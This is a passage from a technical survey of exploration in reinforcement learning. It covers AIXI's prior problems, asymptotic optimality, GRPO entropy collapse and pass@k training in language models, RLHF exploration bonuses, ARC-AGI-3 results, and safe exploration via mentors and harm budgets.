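Leike and Hutter point out that no known rule excludes priors like the dogmatic prior, even though nobody would choose one on purpose. AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction, because a predictor sees the evidence against its wrong forecasts, and changing the language adds at most a constant to the bound on errors. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it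 takes, so it can stay wrong forever about actions it never tries. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the construction beyond a single threatening environment by giving each possible environment a twin that behaves identically under the chosen policy but punishes any deviation.

### Optimal in the long run

One way to rule out permanent mistakes is to require that the agent eventually do as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of this requirement. Let V*_t be the best value available from the agent's position at time t and V^π_t the value of continuing with its own policy π, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class,

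$$V^*_t-V^\pi_t\;\to\;0$$

and weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average gap has to vanish:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(V^*_t-V^\pi_t\big)\;\to\;0$$

In environments with randomness, this must happen with probability 1.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate the difference with two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The strong version requires the probability of pulling the better arm to approach 1, while the weak version requires only that the better arm's share of pulls approach 1. Suppose an agent pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better arm otherwise. After 1,024 steps it has pulled the worse arm 11 times, and that arm's share of pulls keeps shrinking toward zero, so the agent meets the weak version. It fails the strong one because each pull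 of the worse arm loses the same amount of expected reward, however late it comes.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau disproved this in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors* (2010) and extended the result to any fixed prior. In Lattimore and Hutter's summary of the proof, the agent eventually stops exploring.

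The diner shows why Bayes-optimality isn't enough even in a simple bandit. If the new restaurant is good 80 per cent of the time, there is at least a 0.8 per cent chance that she gives up on it after three bad meals or fewer. She then loses 0.2 per evening forever, so the average gap never vanishes. Bayes-optimality allows this because it weights each possible loss by its prior probability and discounts it. Asymptotic optimality rules this out in every environment, but it places no limit on how much the agent loses while learning. An agent could pull the worst arm a million times before it began to learn and still satisfy the strong version of asymptotic optimality.

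Some exploration schedules can't meet the strong version. Lattimore and Hutter consider an environment in which "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". But in another environment, after a long enough run of "down", every later "down" gives a reward of 1. The agent never makes that run, so it can't distinguish the two environments. For any computable discount function, the argument shows that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal over the class of computable environments.

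An agent can avoid this problem by exploring at random, because it can then explore infinitely often while its probability of exploring at any given step falls to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this in an agent called Inq. Most of the time, Inq maximises expected reward as AIXI does. For each number of steps m, it also finds the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain, and takes that plan's next action with a probability proportional to the gain, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m + 1)). It decides again at every step whether to continue such a plan. Its prior leaves only a finite amount of information to gain, so it explores less over time, but any plan from which it could still learn something keeps a chance of being carried out. Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in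 all computable environments, including random ones, if its discounting doesn't make it look further and further ahead over time.

The guarantee comes from the exploration rule added to reward maximisation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes Thompson sampling as an addition that can reduce AIXI's problem with bad priors. Thompson sampling achieves weak asymptotic optimality because the true environment keeps some posterior probability, so the agent repeatedly draws it and acts on it, whatever the agent believed at the start. A dogmatic agent would therefore eventually test the threat. If the threat is real, the agent loses everything. It still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no policy could do better from that point.

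## Exploration when language models are trained by reinforcement

A language model's writing can be treated as an MDP. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and an action as the next token, which is then added to the text. The reward usually comes only at the end. The result of every action is known in advance, unlike in a maze, where an agent has to find out where each door leads. The only unknown is which finished answers will earn the reward.

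In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a program checks the answers, for example by comparing a final number with the right one or by running tests on code. A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model samples a group of answers to one question, and each gets a reward r_i, usually 1 or 0. The algorithm then gives each answer an advantage:

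$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in answers with a negative one. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

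If every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If the model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a correct one. At one success in a million, training would need more than 60,000 such groups on average to find a correct answer to reinforce. The sampling is no more deliberate than pressing random buttons on the 20-step chain. RLVR works because pretraining has already made correct answers to many questions fairly likely.

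### How common answers crowd out rare ones

Even when some answers are correct, GRPO tends to make the model's answers more alike. Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup (2026), in *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization*, trace this to how the algorithm assigns credit. Suppose six of 16 answers solve a problem by algebra, two solve it by geometry and eight are wrong. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1, so algebra gets a total credit of 6 and geometry gets 2. In a simple model where each method is a single choice, an update with step size 0.1 multiplies the odds of algebra over geometry by e^0.4, from 3 to about 4.5. The next group will probably contain fewer geometry answers, and a method that doesn't appear in a group gets no credit.

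When this goes on for long, it leads to entropy collapse. A formula from Cui and colleagues (2025) predicts how a small update changes entropy at a single token:

$$\Delta \mathcal{H} \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{v\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(v),\,\Delta z(v)\big)$$

Here z(v) is the model's score for token v before it converts scores into probabilities. Entropy falls when an update raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, raising the first one's score by 0.1 lowers entropy from 0.325 to 0.306, and the formula predicts a fall of 0.020. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), Yu, Li and Wu compared versions of models saved during training and found that the formula gave the right direction of change in 42 of 44 cases.

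Most of the fall in entropy comes from a small share of tokens with very large covariances, so Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that restrain only those tokens. Clip-Cov limits their updates, and KL-Cov penalises large changes to the policy at those tokens.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Trained models did better than their base models at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k.

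An example shows how the pass@k curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving any problem on each try. After training, it has a 90 per cent chance on four fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 5 to 72 per cent, but its pass@k can never exceed 80 per cent. The base model's pass@k exceeds 80 per cent once k reaches 32.

Later experiments show a similar pattern, though not every time. When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 36.0 to 71.8 per cent with one answer per problem, while pass@64 fell from 94.8 to 93.0 per cent. For the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, pass@64 rose only from 92.8 to 93.0 per cent.

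Large values of k can overstate the base model's ability, since the checker usually tests only the final answer. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses have a 23 per cent chance of including the right one. A base model that varies its answers more therefore solves more problems by luck, whether or not it can do the reasoning.

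Another reply is that the training runs were too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model for much longer on a wider range of tasks, with measures to keep entropy from collapsing. They reported gains over the base model at many values of k, including on tasks where the base model failed no matter how many times they sampled it.

A base model's repeated failures can't prove that an ability gained in training is new. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of about 1 per cent. Language models give almost every possible text some probability, so whether the base model could solve a problem depends on how many tries it gets. The difference between one success in 100 and one in a billion still matters a great deal for training, because GRPO will probably never sample a success at the lower rate. It is therefore more useful to ask whether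 a method can reach answers that ordinary sampling would take too long to find.

### Entropy in right and wrong answers

An entropy bonus is the obvious remedy for entropy collapse, but it rewards varied wrong answers as much as varied right ones. Jin and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both split the entropy of a model's answers Y to a question into three parts:

$$\mathcal{H}(Y)=\mathcal{H}(C)+p\,\mathcal{H}(Y\mid \text{correct})+(1-p)\,\mathcal{H}(Y\mid \text{wrong})$$

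where p is the chance of a correct answer and H(C) is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct.

Jin and colleagues describe two models that each choose among two correct methods and two wrong ones. The first picks the correct methods with probabilities 0.49 and 0.01, and each wrong one with probability 0.25. The second picks each correct method with probability 0.25, and the wrong ones with probabilities 0.49 and 0.01. Both have the same entropy and choose a correct method half the time. But in eight tries, the first has an 8 per cent chance of using its rarer correct method at least once, while the second has a 90 per cent chance for each of its correct methods. In their experiments, GRPO with an entropy bonus kept entropy high but solved relatively few of the mathematics problems within the allowed number of tries.

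Yu and colleagues tested how well overall entropy predicts results by training two models with GRPO and five other algorithms. They also grouped the correct answers by solution strategy and calculated the effective number of strategies, which is e raised to the entropy of the strategies' shares. Two strategies used equally often count as 2, while a 90/10 split counts as 1.38. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the 500 problems, in per cent:

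| Training | One answer | pass@64 | Strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| KL-Cov | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| EP-GRPO | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

GTPO drove token entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its single-answer accuracy was close to GRPO's. KL-Cov kept more entropy, and its single-answer accuracy was slightly lower. Accuracy did not reliably rise or fall with entropy. Wrong answers had higher token entropy than right ones, even on the same questions, so high overall entropy may mostly reflect uncertainty in failed attempts.

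The number of strategies kept was a better guide to pass@64 than entropy was, and ranking the five trained models by either strategies kept or pass@64 gave the same order. This is weak evidence, since the researchers trained each model only once and used one family of models. Entropy still had some use as a warning, because GTPO, which had the least entropy, also had the lowest pass@64 at both model sizes.

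Jin and colleagues' own method, ExPPO, gives more credit to unlikely correct answers than to common ones, and penalises common mistakes more than rare ones. A limit on the adjustment prevents wrong answers from getting positive credit. All three models they tested solved more problems within the allowed tries when trained with ExPPO than with GRPO, whether or not GRPO had an entropy bonus. However, Qwen2.5-7B without this training was still competitive at the largest numbers of tries.

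### Training for the best of several answers

If users will sample k answers and keep a correct one, engineers can train for pass@k directly. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p, the objective and its slope are

$$J_k = 1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \frac{dJ_k}{dp}=k\,(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With k = 8, the slope is about 7.5 at p = 0.01 but less than one millionth at p = 0.9. The objective therefore moves effort from questions the model usually gets right to those it rarely gets right.

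As with ReMax, variety helps only when the model is uncertain. Here it is uncertain because it must answer many questions without knowing which method will work on each. Suppose algebra solves 60 per cent of problems, geometry solves the other 40 per cent, and the model can't tell which kind of problem it has been given. To maximise pass@1, it should always use algebra, which solves 60 per cent. To maximise pass@2, it should use algebra 60 per cent of the time and geometry otherwise, which solves 76 per cent in two tries but only 52 per cent in one.

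Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, worked out how to assign credit to individual answers under this objective. Their method, MaxPO, takes all the subsets of k answers that include answer i and averages the best reward in each. It then subtracts the same average for subsets that leave out answer i. For four answers and k = 2, the advantages are:

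| Correct answers in the group | Each correct answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

When three of a group's four answers are correct, every pair contains a correct one, so the group adds nothing to the update. MaxPO's advantages always add up to zero within a group, which makes the updates less noisy. The advantages in an earlier method, PKPO, were never negative. MaxPO's average pass@256 on five mathematics benchmarks was 5.2 per cent higher than PKPO's with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2.4 per cent higher with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

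As the first row shows, a model trained on pass@k still learns nothing when every answer is wrong. The training preserves variety the model already has, but it doesn't lead the model to search for answers it has never sampled.

### A bonus for unusual reasoning

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, brought deliberate exploration to RLVR. Two answers can use different words for the same argument, so a count of exact texts would be useless. They instead describe each answer by a list of numbers h, the average over its tokens of the activity in the model's last layer, compressed to 512 numbers. The bonus for answer i in a group of k is

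$$b_i = h_i^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_{j=1}^{k}h_jh_j^{\top}$$

This elliptical bonus has the same form as E3B's, with a small constant λ, but Σ summarises the group's answers instead of an episode's observations. The bonus is high for an answer whose h points in a direction few others share. Suppose seven of eight answers have the same h, the eighth answer's h is at right angles to it, all eight vectors have length 1, and λ is 1. Each of the seven then gets a bonus of 1/8, and the eighth gets 1/2.

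The algorithm adds β times this bonus to the reward from the checker. A group of eight wrong answers now has unequal rewards, so the model can learn from it. If GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, the unusual answer in the example gets an advantage of 2.65 whatever the value of β, because β scales the reward differences and the standard deviation equally. Even a small bonus can therefore strongly reinforce a wrong answer when every answer in the group is wrong.

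Tuyls and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way. On AIME 2024, its pass@80 matched the pass@256 of the same model trained with plain GRPO, so it needed less than a third as many samples. On the two other mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with plain GRPO scored below the base model at large k, but the model trained with the bonus did not. The bonus-trained model's answers also tended to have low probability under the base model, whereas plain GRPO shifted answers towards those with high probability.

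These results support the view that a bonus can let RLVR do more than sharpen the base model, but they don't prove it. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and an answer that is unlikely under the base model doesn't necessarily show a new skill. A simpler method that gives larger rewards for correct answers with low probability under the model did slightly better on AIME for k below 64.

In separate tests without training, Tuyls and colleagues used the bonus to pick a varied subset from a large pool of answers before sending it to the checker. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, this cut the number of checks needed to find a correct answer by more than half on four of the tasks. The model still had to write the whole pool, so the method saves effort only when checking answers is laborious. It helped stronger models more and could hurt weak ones, such as the smallest Qwen model, which has half a billion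 parameters. It didn't help when a high sampling temperature had filled the pool with incoherent answers, which look novel but aren't useful.

The strength of a bonus matters even more when nothing checks the model's answers. Some methods reward a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, which drives it towards a single answer, right or wrong. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how large a bonus for rare answers must be to prevent this collapse. In their simplified model, if the algorithm adds the bonus before dividing by the standard deviation, the coefficient must exceed 1/ln(G − 1) for groups of G answers, or about 0.37 for groups of 16. If it adds the bonus afterwards, the coefficient must be two to three times as large. In a test on mathematics problems, a bonus added before the division prevented collapse and raised pass@32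 but lowered pass@1. The bonus keeps right answers among the samples but doesn't indicate which ones are right.

### Optimism about human preferences

For most writing, no program can check whether an answer is good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, asks people which of two answers they prefer and trains a reward model to predict their choices. The language model then maximises the predicted reward r, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

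$$J(\pi,r)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Several researchers tried to make this process optimistic by training the reward model both to fit the comparisons and to make the best achievable value of J as large as possible. They hoped the reward model would then give high rewards to answers nobody had judged yet.

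Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, proved that this bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The best policy for a given reward makes each answer's probability proportional to π_ref times e^(r/β), so the reward can be written in terms of that policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the formula for π is substituted into J, the first term cancels against the penalty, leaving only β ln Z(x). The bonus therefore depends only on Z, while the comparisons depend only on the differences between rewards, and these differences determine π.

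Suppose a reward model scores two answers 1 and 0. Raising both scores by 5 increases the bonus by 5, but the model still predicts that people will prefer the first answer 73 per cent of the time, and the best policy stays the same. The added optimism applies equally to every answer, so it does not encourage the policy to try any of them more often.

With some other penalties in place of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the bonus does have an effect, but it discourages exploration by favouring answers that the reference model already produces often. The proof applies to the original formula. Li and colleagues note that earlier teams changed it when they implemented it, and that some of those versions did encourage exploration.

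Their replacement, the General Exploratory Bonus, adds a correction that depends on the reference model. One version rewards the policy for lowering the probability of answers that the reference model tends to give, which leaves more probability for others. To avoid pushing down good answers, they apply it only to answers that lost a comparison. With the usual penalty, the best version raised the win rate against the starting model from 78.4 to 81.0 per cent for one model and from 73.1 to 75.0 per cent for another. The uncorrected bonus scored the same as no bonus in both cases, which is consistent with the proof.

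The gains were larger on mathematics when the researchers trained only on problems the reference model hadn't solved in two tries. Average pass@16 over three benchmarks rose from 56.9 to as much as 62.8 per cent. But the method treats rarely sampled answers as uncertain. An answer can be rare because it is nonsense, and the reward model may already give it a low score.

### Asking for the most informative comparison

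In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) estimate the reward model's uncertainty directly. Their language model is a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. The reward model has one main output and 100 extra ones, each starting from different random weights. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 answers. The program then picks the pair for which the extra outputs' predictions of which answer a person would prefer have the highest variance.

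If half of these outputs give the first answer a 90 per cent chance and half give it 10 per cent, the variance is 0.16, and a person's choice would be informative. The variance is zero if all of them give it 50 per cent, just as the predictions of models that have learned about a fair coin no longer differ.

In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." A choice between the first two would reveal little beyond a preference for brevity. Asghari and colleagues call the method information-directed exploration, but unlike information-directed sampling, it doesn't weigh information against regret when choosing a pair.

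The program updates both models after every batch of 64 comparisons. Earlier systems of this kind tended to get suddenly worse after a while. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive number to every reinforcement signal. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their system matched ordinary offline RLHF trained on 200,000, a more than tenfold reduction. They project a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but this extends fitted curves well beyond the data.

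Some of the saving comes from updating the models continually, since an online version that chose pairs at random did much better than offline RLHF. A reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated all the human choices, both in training and in the final evaluation. Real people are less consistent and may differ from the simulator in ways that affect the result, so the tenfold saving still needs to be tested with human judges.

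### Exploring during a task

In the methods described so far, the training algorithm explores across episodes. A language model can also explore within an episode, using the text of its earlier actions and their results as memory while its weights stay fixed.

Early tests found that language models explored badly. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues described multi-armed bandits in words to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step and a summary of each arm's results instead of the raw history. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues found that Gemma 2 models settled too early on the best arm they had seen. The models often worked out what a good strategy would do but did not do it. Reinforcement learning on the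 models' own written reasoning made them explore more.

Those models are now old, but the explanation still matters for training. Suppose a game hides a prize worth 1 behind one of four doors and leaves it there for three episodes. In each episode, the agent can either open one door or read a sign that shows where the prize is. If training counts only the current episode's reward, reading the sign earns nothing and opening a door earns 1/4 on average, so the agent never reads the sign.

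Meta-reinforcement learning would instead count the reward from all three episodes, as RL² does, and include the record of earlier episodes in the model's prompt. A model that tries a new door each time until it finds the prize earns 1/4 + 1/2 + 3/4 = 1.5 on average. Reading the sign first earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2, so it is now the best policy. The model must still sometimes read the sign during training, or the algorithm will have no such episode to reinforce. Rentschler and Roberts avoided this problem by collecting their training data with random actions.

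### Learning the rules of unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests exploration within a task much more directly. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an agent has to get information by acting, build a model of how the game works, decide what its goal might be and plan how to reach it.

At the launch, the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent. The Decoder reported a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-made harness, the software that connects a model to the game. It scored 97.1 per cent on a game it was prepared for and 0 on an unfamiliar one. The model could evidently read the screen and send valid moves, but the strategies built into the harness didn't carry over to the unfamiliar game.

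By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on its Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the difference. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories so it can keep using them. Astra reached the higher score at a lower reasoning setting and for $19,000 instead of $26,000, so extra computation doesn't explain the gap.

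Memory had already made a large difference for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of retaining the model's reasoning and compressing long histories. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings. An agent that forgets the results of its experiments has to repeat them, and may seem bad at exploring when its real problem is memory.

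The 62.7 per cent is the fairer figure for comparing models from different companies, and it is still a very large rise in six months. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, which would be hard to do by trying moves at random. But the score also rewards modelling and planning, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from better exploration. The games are also deterministic, so an agent can learn what an action does in a given state by trying it once, as on the 20-step chain. In a noisy environment, it would also have to judge how many times to repeat each experiment.

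## Exploring where mistakes cannot be undone

A trap is a state from which the agent can never again reach the reward that was available to it before, such as when a robot drives off a cliff. Most guarantees about exploration assume that the environment is ergodic, which rules out traps. Cohen and colleagues call an environment ergodic if, for any two states, some policy takes the agent from the first to the second with probability 1, so the agent can recover from every mistake.

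UCRL2's regret bound grows with the diameter D, the average number of steps needed to travel between the two states farthest apart. If the agent can't leave some state, D is infinite and the bound no longer limits regret. UCBVI avoids this problem because its environment resets after every episode, so a mistake can lose at most one episode's reward.

On the 20-step chain, R-max fails at most 20 times because a wrong button only sends the agent back to the start. If a wrong button broke the machine for good, the agent would have one attempt. With no clue about which buttons are right, no method could do better than one chance in 1,048,576.

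Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the problem to a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, the other leads to 0 forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Suppose it picks the left action with probability p. Over T steps, its expected regret is (1 − p)T if the left action is the good one and pT if it is the bad one. One of these is at least T/2, so no policy can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

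A safe alternative doesn't remove the dilemma. Suppose the agent can also stay where it is for a known reward of 0.5 per step, while a single untested button leads to a reward of either 1 or 0 per step forever. Compared with the best choice, the agent loses 0.5 per step if it never presses a button that leads to 1, or if it presses one that leads to 0. It can't both test every action and be sure of avoiding the trap.

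Theorists avoid this result by assuming that errors are recoverable, that the agent knows something about the dangers beforehand, or that it can get outside help. Plaut and colleagues point out that asymptotic optimality belongs with the first assumption, because an agent already in Hell still counts as optimal.

### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

Cohen and colleagues proved that even this forgiving standard is ruinous in a dangerous environment. They discuss three agents that meet it in all computable environments:

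- The Thompson sampling agent acts on each environment it draws for a whole interval, and these intervals get longer over time.
- BayesExp explores in bursts. When the most informative plan offers more expected information gain than a threshold, the agent follows it for a whole burst, like a knowledge-seeking agent. Otherwise it maximises expected reward. The threshold falls over time, but the agent has only a finite amount to learn, so bursts become rarer.
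- Inq also considers informative plans that it could have begun some steps earlier, which gives it a chance of completing any of them. Cohen and colleagues avoided committing it to whole plans because long expeditions would then make the value of its policy plummet again and again.

Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, and the other two are weakly so. Simpler rules can miss rare opportunities. Suppose an agent explores at random with probability 1/t at step t, and an important feature of the environment is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The expected number of random actions at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to just 1 over the agent's whole life.

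The theorem needs what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. With values scaled between 0 and 1, it requires that in the true environment μ

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) < 1$$

with probability 1, where h is the history so far. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but its expected future can't come arbitrarily close to uninterrupted maximum reward.

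Suppose a robot passes an unmarked switch every day, and each flip of the switch destroys the robot with probability 0.001. The robot flips it five times, survives, and never touches it again. Some computable environment behaves like the real one until the sixth flip and then gives the maximum reward forever. The robot's record is the same in both environments because it never makes that flip. In the second environment, a value of 1 is available every day, but the robot's own value stays below 1 by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero, so the robot isn't strongly asymptotically optimal.

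A strongly optimal robot must therefore flip the switch infinitely often if it can. Its chance of surviving 10,000 flips is about one in 22,000, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. The threat in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior kept the agent from trying anything new, and the imagined heaven has the opposite effect.

The same argument covers any computable plan of fixed length, in any situation that keeps recurring and that a program can recognise. So for every event E, with probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either causes or witnesses E, or E becomes inaccessible. E is inaccessible when no plan of this kind, in any such recurring situation, still has at least some fixed positive chance of bringing it about. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only opportunities that keep arising in a non-vanishing share of time steps.

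The phrase "destroyed or incapacitated" comes from taking E to be the agent's destruction, which Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. Destruction could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, and the theorem holds either way. If destruction becomes inaccessible instead, they call the agent incapacitated. A chess program loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself, but an autopilot that can no longer crash the plane has probably lost control of it.

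The proof doesn't establish when this must happen, and it applies only to agents that must do well in every computable environment. A designer who could safely rule out the imagined heavens could build an agent that leaves the switch alone. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, but an asymptotically optimal agent would eventually have to.

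### Agents that may stop exploring

AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has two levers and a discount factor of 0.9. The first lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The second either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second lever never giving a reward, 1/4 to it giving 1 from the start, 1/12 to it giving 1 from the next step, and so on.

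Trying the second lever immediately and then using the better one is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always pulling the first. If the agent instead first tries the second lever at step 100 and gets nothing, it believes with probability 102/103 that the lever will never pay. Another try is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent returns to the first lever permanently. It may miss rewards if the second lever starts paying at step 101, but it also avoids any later pull that could have destroyed the agent.

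Stopping exploration does not guarantee safety either, because a bad prior can lead AIXI into a trap. To explore safely, an agent needs a reliable source of information about danger other than its own accidents.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor whenever it explores. The rest of the time, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. The probability of handing over at step t is

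$$\beta_t=\sum_{m\ge 1} w_m \sum_{k<m,\;k\le t} \min\left\{\frac{\eta\, I_{m,k}}{m},\; 1\right\},\qquad w_m=\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}$$

Here I_{m,k} is the information about the environment and the mentor's policy that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from watching the mentor for m steps. The constant η sets how readily Mentee asks for help, and the weights w_m keep the total from exceeding 1. Inq's rule is very similar, but Inq carries out the most informative plan itself, however dangerous it is.

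With probability 1, β falls to zero and the value of Mentee's policy eventually at least matches that of the mentor's. The mentor needn't be good at the task, so Mentee may end up doing better. The proof assumes that Mentee's priors include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that its horizon doesn't keep growing.

The designer also has to trust the mentor to stay out of traps. If a mentor can recognise every dangerous action, Cohen and colleagues think it is better to have the mentor veto those actions. Their method is meant for mentors who avoid some dangers without being able to recognise them. Even a trustworthy mentor makes only the exploration safe, and Mentee can still fall into a trap while exploiting if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

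In experiments, Mentee ran on a 10-by-10 grid. Some cells held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 three quarters of the time, and others held traps that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which all explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of steps. Its advantage came largely from having a mentor with perfect knowledge of the danger, which few real tasks provide.

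Mentee is an idealised agent with a prior over all computable environments. Plaut and colleagues assume no such prior, but their agent must be able to measure how similar two states are. If μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in state s, and π^m is the mentor's policy, they require

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

This approach requires that an action the mentor recommended in one state be nearly as safe in similar states. The agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm. Before taking an action, it looks for the most similar state in which the mentor recommended that action. If that state is too far from the current one, the agent asks for help.

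The agent's regret and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than T, even though the agent is never reset. Regret here compares the agent with a mentor who started from the same state, so falling into a trap counts against the agent for the rest of the run. According to the paper, this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown environment with infinitely many states and irreparable errors.

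The number of questions can still be very large. If n numbers describe each state, the bound over T steps is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 questions in a million steps for n = 1 and about 530,000 for n = 10.

Recognising unfamiliar states is also hard in practice. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests on CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The two best methods for deciding when to ask for help were asking when the policy had no clearly preferred action and asking at random times during the level. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. An agent can safely ask late in CoinRun because running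 to the wrong place is harmless, but it couldn't do that near a cliff.

A person can sometimes undo a mistake that an agent can't. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents to detect and avoid states they couldn't leave by themselves, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table, and to call for help if they got stuck. This reduces the need for human monitoring, but it works only for states that a person can get the agent out of.

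### A budget for harm

A designer who can measure harm can give the agent a limit on it. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step, separate from the reward, and asks for

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d$$

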